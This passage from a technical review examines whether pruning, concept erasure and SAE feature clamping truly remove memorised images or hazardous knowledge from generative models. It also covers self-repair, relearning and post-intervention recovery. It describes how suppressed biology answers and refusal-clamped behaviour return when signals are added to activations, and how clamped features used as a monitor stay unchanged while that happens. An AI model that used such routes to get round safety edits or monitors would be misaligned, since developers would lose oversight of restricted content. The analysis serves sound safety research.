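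The result doesn't depend much on the exact limit either. With three times the effort, 25% of non-memorised images crossed the threshold, compared with 99% of memorised images after pruning with NeMo and 91% after pruning with Wanda. The separation was less clear for template copying, where the rates on the foreground measure were 35% after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, against 7% for non-memorised images.

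These controls are imperfect because they compare different pictures. A podcast cover may be easier to draw than a street scene, whether or not the model was trained on it. The cleanest control would be a model trained without the memorised images, but the team doesn't report one. Still, the pictures the model had generated itself were presumably easy for it to draw, and they took much longer than the memorised ones. This is hard to explain unless the pruned weights still held most of what was needed to produce the training images.

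### Is the memory spread through the network?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local at all. They made three measurements using one memorised image and 100 different embeddings that produce it.

On average, the embeddings were further apart than 100 random embeddings or the embeddings of 100 ordinary prompts. The team found one near almost every place it looked, so blocking the region around the caption would miss most of them.

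The internal activations also varied. With the starting noise fixed, they differed about as much between two embeddings for the same image as between prompts for two different memorised images. This adds little to the first measurement for the value layers that NeMo edits, because those layers only multiply the embedding by a fixed matrix, so widely separated embeddings will usually give widely separated activations. The feed-forward layers that Wanda edits are a better test. Their activations for the same image were slightly more alike but still varied a lot.

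Finally, the team ran each pruning method on different embeddings for the same image and compared the weights it selected. They measured agreement as the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of four weights with two in common score 2/6, or 0.33. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the rest, partly because it selected no weights in three of the seven layers and the team counted two empty lists as perfect agreement. For both methods, lists for the same image agreed about as well as lists for different images.

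That last comparison is the strongest evidence against localisation, because if the listed weights stored a particular image, the list should match other lists for that image better than lists for other images. But it doesn't show that memorisation is spread evenly. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005, so Wanda's lists probably overlap far more than they would by chance. The lists may identify weights that matter for strong responses to prompts in general, which would also explain the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found.

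The team also points out that NeMo and Wanda place the memorisation weights in different layers. This is weaker evidence, since NeMo searches only value layers and Wanda only feed-forward ones, so they could not have chosen the same weights. The measurements on embeddings, activations and weights also all come from a single image. The repeated NeMo experiment covered the verbatim set and is probably the best evidence that a model can produce the same image by many routes. As with the localisation tests on language models, successful removal turned out to be poor evidence of where the information is stored.

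### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues' own remedy trains all the weights of the denoising network rather than trying to find the right units. They first used a model pruned with NeMo to generate substitute pictures that resemble each memorised image without copying it. They then trained the network to produce these substitutes from the embeddings that had produced the copies, mixing in ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities. During training, they repeatedly searched for embeddings that still produced copies and trained against those too.

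After five passes through the memorised images, the usual prompts produced no copies, but other embeddings still recovered 2% of the images. The same test recovered 39% after SISS, a fine-tuning method for deleting individual images, and 97% to 98% after two concept-unlearning methods. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 6% of the images were still recoverable after the remedy.

The team describes this as true removal, but its own extra tests support a more limited claim. Doubling the search effort brought back 29% of the images, compared with 8% for images that the unedited model had never memorised. Training against longer searches reduced the 29% to 5%. By this test, the resulting model is much closer to one that never memorised the images.

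The process takes about 20 seconds per image, plus 10 seconds per image for each pass, on one high-end graphics processor, or a little over two hours for 112 images and five passes. The developer must already know which images the model has memorised. FID, a measure of image quality, improved slightly from 14.4 to 13.6, but another quality measure got worse. A model trained to predict people's preferences ranked five versions of the generator from 1 (best) to 5. The average rank was 2.61 for the unedited model, 2.97 for NeMo and 3.19 for the fine-tuned model. One more round of training on 80,000 ordinary images improved the fine-tuned model's rank to 2.74 and left 3% of the memorised images recoverable.

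Images deleted by fine-tuning can reappear as the model is changed to meet later deletion requests. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 faces one after another from a model trained on celebrity portraits, checking each face straight after its deletion and again at the end. Of the faces that passed the first check, 7.9% were back by the end with SISS, and about half with three other methods, without any further training on those faces. Kim and colleagues' method reduced this to 3.1%. They did not test Kowalczuk and colleagues' remedy, which removed all its images together.

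## How the rest of the network compensates

The pruned image generators copied their training images again when researchers changed the input. In a language model, ablation can fall short even on the prompt researchers used to choose the units, because other parts of the network make up for the loss within the same run, an effect called *self-repair*.

To measure it, researchers compare two quantities. A unit's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the right next token, with every other unit held at its usual activity. Its *total effect* is how far the score moves when they ablate the unit and let everything after it respond. Then

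self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the unit's direct effect)

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. Ablating it removes that 2.0, but the score falls by only 0.6. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so the rest of the network has made up 70% of the loss.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, when they did this to attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top answer than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

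Late MLP blocks also contributed to the recovery. In the intact model, many of them lowered the score of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The paper also reports that, for layer 23 of 32, compensation explains 92% of the variation in later layers' contributions, which is a different measure from the share of the score restored.

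It isn't obvious why a network would learn to compensate for missing parts. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described backup heads in 2022, suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spares. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates, and it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor spares in the same way.

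### Partial, noisy and partly arithmetic

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, concentrating on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between heads and between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head that had supported the right answer even raised that answer's score. Developers therefore can't assume that the 70% found in Chinchilla applies in every case.

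Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP block comes after them. The explanation is *layer normalisation*, a rescaling step that works like this:

1. The outputs of all the layers add up to a final vector.
2. Before turning this vector into scores, the model divides it by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length.
3. The ablated head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the sum. Removing it shortens the vector, and S falls to a smaller number S′.
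4. The model divides everything that remains by S′, which enlarges the scores that the other parts produce.

For a head in the last layer, the result is

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (old score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the old score is 10, the head's direct effect is 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.05, the score changes by 0.05 × 10 − 1.05 × 2.0 = −1.6. This drop is 0.4 smaller than the direct effect, and the difference counts as self-repair even though no other unit has changed its output.

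Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's figure between 0% and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result more as a sign that the mechanism matters than as a precise measurement.

This mechanism probably matters less for restricted content than the 30% figure suggests. The final normalisation multiplies every token's score by the same factor. This can make the model more confident but, apart from the effect of fixed offsets, can't change which token scores highest, so it won't restore a right answer that an ablation has dropped below a wrong one. Normalisation inside earlier layers could do more, because later layers compute something new from the rescaled vector.

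A few MLP neurons account for much of the remaining repair. Like the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla, these neurons often counteract the head when it is active and do so less when it is ablated. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, so a developer who wanted to ablate them too could not rely on a short, fixed list. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

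### A backup, or an opponent with nothing left to oppose

The 1.4 in the opening example could come from a backup that was inactive until the head was ablated and then added 1.4. It could also come from a unit that had been subtracting 1.4 and stopped once the head's output was gone. In that case, the head and the opposing unit together contributed only 0.6, and the ablation removed all of it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent repair is often of the second kind, and they call such opponents *counterweights*. They had four open chat models judge whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The team adjusted the core neurons in steps and, at each step, measured the contribution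 of later units to the right verdict.

They express each step as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the researcher sets the neuron to, m is the midpoint between its activity on the statement and on the twin, and Δ is its activity on the twin minus its activity on the statement. For example, if a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false twin, then m is 5 and Δ is −2.

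| Neuron set to | Dose λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | the intact model |
| 5 | 0 | no sign of which statement it is |
| 4 | −1 | the twin's value |
| 0 | −5 | far outside the range for this pair |

Zero is therefore not a neutral value for this neuron. Setting the neuron to zero moves its activity five times as far from the midpoint as either statement does, toward "false". Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but not for every pair. If another pair has activities of 5.6 and 5.4, and the overall mean is 5, the dose is again −5, because the formula divides by a very small difference. In the team's data, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

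Between −1 and 1, a later unit's contribution E to the right verdict followed roughly a straight line:

E = own + γλ

A counterweight has a negative slope, γ. If "own" is 0 and γ is −1.4, the unit contributes −1.4 in the intact model and 0 when the dose is 0, and an ablation study would record the increase of 1.4 as repair. A backup that switched on only once the signal disappeared would instead have a flat contribution as the dose fell, followed by a rise. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

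Independent evidence suggests that layers often oppose each other even in models that nobody has ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

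This makes it plausible that the counterweight account explains much of the self-repair, but 52 out of 81 is not an estimate of how much. Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and tested one task at one token. They also say that their results do not rule out units that do switch on after an ablation. In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a head's output usually shortens the final vector, while swapping a neuron's value for the twin's need not.

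### Heads that take over

The best-documented backup components are in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink, three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three heads on such prompts, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

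The team then repeated the ablation while holding those eight heads at their usual outputs, which reduced the right name's lead by another 0.57. The heads' response was therefore helping to preserve the answer. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit and classed seven of the ten heads they could reach as counterweights. Their account is close to Gong and colleagues', because a counterweight only has to contribute less when the signal is strong and can still favor the right answer overall. For example, with "own" at 2.0 and γ at −1.4, a head contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 2.0 when the dose is 0, which Gong and colleagues would reasonably call a backup. The two groups disagree about whether the head was already responding to the signal before the ablation. Either way, it can supply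 the answer afterwards, so a developer would have to ablate it too.

### When either unit is enough

With plain redundancy, the surviving unit doesn't need to change its output when the other is removed, because its usual output is already enough. An alarm with two sensors works this way if either sensor can set it off. The freezing test distinguishes redundancy from active compensation by holding the surviving unit at its usual output. Removing the other unit then has a visible effect only if the surviving unit had been compensating.

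Attention can compensate for a suppressed position by shifting its weight to another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions in a text. An attention head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the first position, the weights must still add up to 1, so the second position gets all the weight and the output stays at 1. The output falls only if the researcher suppresses both. The gradient for each position is also close to zero, so gradient attribution can miss both.

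In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for redundancy in how two multilingual models answer factual questions. They report pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone hardly changed the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowered it considerably. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups of neurons that can each express the same fact.

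These results bear more directly on stored knowledge than those from the name-choosing task, but a neuron that affects a factual answer may not store the fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that zeroing the 20 neurons ranked highest by a standard method for finding "knowledge neurons" raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Many of the same neurons also ranked highly for unrelated facts, which suggests that they route information from elsewhere.

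### How many units to cut

The invented numbers below give the combined contribution of two units, A and B, to the score of a restricted answer.

| | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup that supplies 1.4 when A is gone | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight that subtracts 1.4 while A is active | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A and B are redundant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

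If B is purely a counterweight to A, ablating A is enough to stop the restricted answer, and ablating B alone makes that answer more likely. If B is a backup or a redundant unit, both must be ablated. If there are five redundant units, ablating only four of them has no effect.

Searching for such a set by trial and error quickly becomes impractical, because 50 candidate units form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and more than two million sets of five. For this reason, Chen and colleagues tested only pairs. They also warn that the neurons in a pair may each be involved in other facts.

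Gong and colleagues' method needs much less computation when some of the units are already known. They ablate the known units first, then rank every other head by how much larger its ablation effect is than in the intact model. In the table, ablating B has no effect on its own when B is a backup or a redundant unit, but has an effect of 1.4 or 2.0 once A is gone. On GPT-2 Small, the method scored a documented backup higher than another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit.

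### From next words to restricted content

These experiments mostly measured next-word predictions, such as a name, a fact or the word "true", rather than restricted content. Multiple-choice WMDP questions are similar in form, so self-repair could plausibly preserve some of a model's answers to them. The effect on a long hazardous explanation is harder to predict, because the model makes hundreds of predictions and each depends on the ones before it. None of the experiments involved an image generator.

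The 70% and 30% figures also describe units that directly affect the next-token prediction. Many SAE edits for hazardous knowledge act on middle layers, where a feature may affect the output mainly through later layers. Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear how far their mechanisms apply to these indirect effects.

The warning about zero probably applies less to SAE features than to neurons, because most features are at or near zero on most text. It applies more to strong negative clamps. A clamp at −20 sets a feature to a value it never has naturally, and Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight line stops working beyond a dose of −1. They suggest that counterweights might also help explain why unlearned behaviour returns after further training, but they have no evidence for this.

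The lesson about choosing units carries over best. Most of the SAE methods measured activity only in the intact model, which would reveal a redundant feature that was already active but not a backup that becomes active only after another feature is removed. When Farrell and colleagues set the evolution feature to zero and the model still answered the bat question, they could not tell whether another feature had become active to compensate or the features already active were enough. Measuring the other features again with the evolution feature held at zero would help distinguish these explanations.

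## What an ablation leaves in the model's activations

Even when an ablation disables exactly the units it targets, the restricted information can remain in the activations, where later layers can use it. The best available guarantee against this comes from *linear concept erasure*, which edits activations so that linear classifiers can no longer detect a chosen concept in them.

### The guarantee for linear classifiers

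Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, edit activations that each have a label, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. After this edit, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), no linear classifier can predict the label with lower average loss (the error score that training minimises) than a constant guess. They prove that an edit has this effect exactly when it makes the average activation the same for every label.

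Half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's score at the average of a class equals its average score over that class. With the usual (convex) loss functions, spreading the scores around that average cannot lower the loss. So the classifier does no better on the real activations than it would if every activation equaled its class average. If the class averages are the same, it does no better than a classifier that ignores the activations.

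Among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector, LEACE achieves this with the smallest mean squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here h is an activation and μ is the average activation. The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract μ.
2. Apply W, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the concept.
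4. Apply W⁺, which undoes the rescaling.
5. Subtract the result from h.

With two classes, LEACE reduces to r(h) = h − (w·(h − μ))d, where h is the activation, μ is the average activation, and d is the difference between the class averages. The vector w contains the weights of the least-squares predictor of the concept, scaled so that w·d = 1. LEACE uses w to measure the concept and d to subtract it, while directional ablation uses one vector for both.

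A small invented example shows the difference. An activation has two coordinates, each with average 0 and variance 4, and their covariance is 2. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the class averages equal, with a mean squared change of 4. LEACE instead sets it to half the second coordinate, its best linear estimate, which also makes the class averages equal but with a mean squared change of 3.

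After the edit, logistic regression could no longer recover gender from BERT encodings of biographies, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing a concept at one layer of a language model is not enough, because later layers can compute it again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore edited every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier ones. They used this method to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still match that predictor, so the edits must have damaged something else as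 well. Belrose and colleagues say the method still needs tests on much narrower concepts and on behaviour.

### Where equal averages are not enough

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the concept is their product.

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

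Both classes average (0, 0), so the concept correlates with neither coordinate. LEACE's projection P is therefore zero, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, but multiplying the two coordinates recovers the concept every time.

The model can compute whether the coordinates a and b, each +1 or −1, match without multiplying them. ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 equals +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Two neurons in a later MLP block could compute this, so a guarantee against linear classifiers doesn't prevent the rest of the network from using the concept.

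Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary in practice, because interpretability research has found that networks encode many features as linear directions, but tests on image encoders are discouraging. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the embeddings that four image models produce for photographs of celebrities, then tried to recover attributes of the faces. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the level of chance, on the data used to fit the edit. LEACE guarantees that score mathematically, so it isn't evidence that the edit succeeded. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, and a small neural network averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The guarantee held only approximately outside the fitting data, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover most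 of the information.

A second problem arises when the concept to erase is associated with something the developer wants to keep. Suppose 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of harmless texts are about biology, and a linear score is 1 for biology and 0 for everything else. The score then averages 0.8 on hazardous texts and 0.2 on harmless ones. An edit could make the averages equal by lowering the score of every hazardous text by 0.6. But a hazardous biology text would then score 0.4 and a harmless one 1, so anyone who knows a text is about biology could tell from the score whether it is hazardous.

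He, Li and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is unavoidable when two binary labels are associated and the edit keeps any linear signal for one of them. The edit then cannot make the other label linearly unreadable both overall and within each group. They also found the gap in chest X-rays, where they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube while trying to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Classifiers that also received the diagnosis still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

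The erasure lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's only from 0.918 to 0.897. It left the association between tube and diagnosis largely undetectable by linear probes but did not remove it. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the two groups' averages, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

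The same effect may explain a result in the LEACE paper. Belrose and colleagues measured how differently a profession classifier treated men and women in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings. Gender and profession are associated, so we would expect from the theorem that some difference within professions survives.

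### Erasing nonlinear information

A stronger aim is statistical independence, where no classifier can get any information about the concept from the edited activation. An early attempt, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), used a kernel, a function that implicitly maps activations into a larger space, and erased the concept linearly there. This prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering gender, but other nonlinear classifiers still could.

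*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence between embeddings and an attribute such as gender or race. With suitable kernels, the measure is zero only when the two are independent. After the best earlier methods, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender or race at 8 to 12 percentage points above chance on three datasets of embeddings from an unmodified BERT, and at 12 to 14 points above chance on embeddings from BERT models fine-tuned for each task. Obliviator brought the classifiers down to about chance, but it usually worsened performance on the intended task, such as classifying sentiment. The loss was smaller when the encoders had labels for that task, and smaller again on embeddings from some more capable models. It grew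 when the researchers skewed the sample so that race and sentiment were associated, as hazardous and ordinary biology are.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which nonlinear erasure would be perfect. An encoder e turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the concept's value c. Training minimises

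‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · dependence(z, c)

If z is independent of the concept c, it contains no information about c. If x can also be rebuilt exactly from z and c, then z keeps everything in x except the concept, so the erasure is complete and removes nothing else.

But the proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and Simai and colleagues concede that training isn't guaranteed to reach either condition. On BERT biographies, their code kept about 74% accuracy on profession with gender accuracy near chance, compared with about 56% and 61% for two versions of Obliviator. On embeddings from a small LLaMA model, gender accuracy was around 63% in the result they highlight.

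A code by itself can't replace an activation inside a running language model, because later layers expect the original format. To reduce toxic text from Qwen2.5-7B, Simai and colleagues kept the original activation h and added a correction:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Here c stands for "toxic" and c′ for "non-toxic". Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at β = 1 and to 0.018 at β = 3, while the new text's perplexity under the unmodified model rose from 3.44 to 3.81 at β = 1 and to 6.86 at β = 3. The suppression is useful, but the erasure theorem doesn't apply to it because h itself stays in the sum.

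Other work has similar limits. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the edit kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents an edit that guarantees perfect erasure if the activations take a finite number of values and their distribution is known, but that distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

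Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no practical edit can stop every nonlinear method from recovering a concept without also destroying other information. In the worst case, an activation could encode the concept in something like a cipher, which an erasure method couldn't detect but a later layer could have learned to decode.

These methods are also poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge. They erase a label, such as gender, from activations that researchers have already labelled. Erasing the label "virology" would hide a text's topic, but the model could still hold thousands of facts about viruses.

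### Features that split or absorb one another

SAEs look better suited to this problem because they produce a large dictionary of features without needing labels. But they have no guarantee like LEACE's, and a feature can cover less than its name suggests.

One reason is *feature splitting*. A small SAE might have one feature for virology, where a larger one has separate features for influenza, vaccines and viral genetics. Ablating only some of these leaves the rest working. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes features in an image classifier that look like an example of this. One responds mainly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, and another responds to the rear landing gear strut of the Dash 8. Windows on business jets and on airliners also have separate features. Ablating a single feature that seems to represent landing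 gear would therefore miss landing gear on most aircraft.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding in certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. The usual SAE training objective encourages this, because it penalises total feature activity. Suppose that g is a direction for virology and s is a direction for influenza, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that a text about influenza produces the activation g + s. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

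| Representation | Feature activities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virology and influenza features | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One influenza feature pointing along g + s | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reproduce the activation exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. An SAE that learns the second will have a virology feature that responds to many viruses but stays at zero on influenza. Ablating that feature has no effect on a text about influenza, and a clamp that acts only on active features never triggers on such a text.

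Common ways of choosing features make this worse. Selecting features that are active on a large share of the forget set favours the general virology feature and may exclude the influenza feature, which is active on only a few texts. Looking at the inputs that most activate the virology feature wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would all be about viruses.

### The error that the clamp adds back

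Even a complete list of features covers only the part of the activation that the SAE can reconstruct. The clamp described earlier adds the rest, the reconstruction error, back unchanged, so any restricted information in the error stays in the activation no matter how the clamp changes the features.

Farrell and colleagues' model predicted text much worse when they left out the error, so the model had been using at least part of it.

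Even a small SAE error can contain most of a narrow target. Sharma's SAE explained 99.78% of the variance in the classifier's activations, but a target as narrow as one of Zehavi and colleagues' invented authors accounts for so little variance that an SAE could leave most of it in the error without lowering the overall percentage much.

Adding the error back leaves a way around the features, but dropping it to close this route would damage the model's other abilities.

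### Are the clamped features the only route?

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested for *post-intervention recovery*, the return of a suppressed behaviour while the clamp stays on. They started from cases where the unedited model showed the behaviour and the clamp or ablation stopped it. They added a signal to the activations, without changing the model's weights, and checked whether the behaviour came back and whether the clamped features had moved.

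| Test | What the edit had suppressed | What returned | Clamped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | the right option | 90 of 91 cases | no measured change |
| Name prediction in GPT-2 Small | the right name's lead over the wrong one | 37 of 37 cases | 1.6% became active again |
| Probe benchmark | a probe's detection of a text's category | about 75% of cases | almost no reactivation |

The biology test used only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. In the name task, a model must choose "Mary" over "John". In the benchmark, a probe classified texts such as biographies and product reviews, and the researchers ablated the SAE features that the benchmark assigns to each category.

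Holding the clamped features fixed made little difference to recovery. With them fixed, 90 of the 91 biology answers returned, and the rate on the probe benchmark was about 75%. When the team let them move freely, all 91 returned, and the rate was about 82%. The added signals therefore did not work mainly by undoing the clamp. In another test, features were clamped to make a model refuse harmful requests. The suppressed behaviour usually returned there too, and most of the recovery came through the part of the activation that the SAE's features don't account for.

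Based on these results, Cui and colleagues distinguish a *causal handle* from a *complete bottleneck*. A set of features is a causal handle for a behaviour if changing the features changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if no permitted change elsewhere in the activations can bring the behaviour back while the features are clamped.

Most ablation experiments on language models test whether changing the chosen features changes the output. When clamping features lowers a model's biology score, those features evidently affect its answers. Treating the clamp as a safeguard also assumes that the model can't produce the answers without those features, and the cases where answers were recovered are direct evidence that this assumption was false for the features tested.

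I think the definition of a bottleneck is very hard to meet, though. Clamping 20 features constrains at most 20 directions in a space that usually has thousands. If a researcher can add almost anything in the remaining directions, I would expect some signal to produce the desired answer. So the result depends heavily on which changes are allowed, and on how easily the same changes would produce answers that the clamp had never suppressed.

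### Did the answer survive, or did the signal supply it?

It is tempting to conclude from the biology result that the answer was still present in the activations after the clamp. The argument would go:

1. The unedited model gave the right answer.
2. With the clamp on, it gave a wrong one.
3. With the clamp still on and a signal added, it gave the right answer again.
4. So the clamped activations still held the answer.

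The last step doesn't follow, because the researchers fitted the signal to the correct answer. A signal with thousands of numbers can easily carry the two bits needed to choose one of four options, or the one bit needed to choose between two names. It could make the model choose option A whether or not anything in the clamped activations favoured that answer.

In Farrell and colleagues' bat question, a strong negative clamp, which is itself a vector added to the model's activations, made the model choose a wrong option with near certainty. There is no reason to think the clamp recovered a hidden belief in that option, so an added vector can also produce the right answer without relying on retained knowledge.

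The most direct control would be to fit signals to the *wrong* options, with the same limits on signal size and on how far the clamped features can move. If wrong answers appeared as easily as right ones, the 90 recoveries would show only that the model is easy to steer towards any answer. If right answers needed much smaller signals, the activations would have to contain something that made those answers easier to produce. A second control would be to run the test on a model that had never learned the material. Kowalczuk and colleagues used non-memorised images for a similar purpose when they tested pruned image generators.

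Cui and colleagues report neither control, but they did vary the size of the signal on six biology cases. The smallest signals restored no answers, a medium one restored four, and larger ones restored all six. So an arbitrarily small signal isn't enough, but without the same figures for wrong answers, we can't tell whether right answers need a smaller signal than wrong ones.

Another informative test would fit a single signal to some questions and try it on others. Cui and colleagues fitted a separate signal to each case, so each signal could contain the answer to its case. A single signal couldn't contain the answers to questions it wasn't fitted to, as long as the position of the right option varied. If it still restored the right answers to those questions, they must have come from the clamped model.

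The samples are also small. The 91 biology cases are different orderings of answer options, and with at most 24 orderings per question, they could come from as few as four questions. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 94.0% to 99.8% treats the cases as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide about other questions. The name task has 37 prompts and a very simple answer. Cui and colleagues present their findings as proof that recovery is possible in the cases they tested, and say that other SAEs or broader clamps might do better.

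Clamping does not remove knowledge from the model, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Because the controls are missing, we don't know whether the answer also survives in the activations after the clamp, but feature splitting, absorption and reconstruction error in SAEs all give reasons to suspect that it often does.

The test also assumes full access to the model's internals. A user who can only type prompts can't add signals to its activations, and anyone who has that access could usually remove the clamp instead. The greater practical danger is therefore that a developer would trust the features as a monitor. In the biology test, the clamped features showed no measurable change while nearly every suppressed answer returned, so a developer watching only those features would have seen nothing wrong.

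## What happens when an ablated model is trained again

Further training might undo even an ablation that blocked restricted content on every input. Developers routinely *fine-tune* finished models, training them a little more on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Researchers call the return of lost knowledge during further training *relearning*.

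Small, local changes to a model tend to be less durable than what it learned originally. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. The model usually kept a smaller share of the inserted facts than of the facts it already knew, about 80% of which survived. The inserted facts lasted as well as the original ones when the researchers froze the first 40 of the model's 48 layers, including the edited one. A developer can freeze those layers, but someone who downloads and retrains the model doesn't have to. The experiment tested insertions, not ablations, so it is only suggestive here.

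### Pruning half of a network

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) describes the most direct test on ablated units. Lo, Cohen and Barez trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, for three epochs each (passes through the data) to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then tried to remove the concept of location names.

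They scored each neuron by how differently it behaved on location names and on other words:

s = |(mean activity on location names) − (mean activity on other words)|

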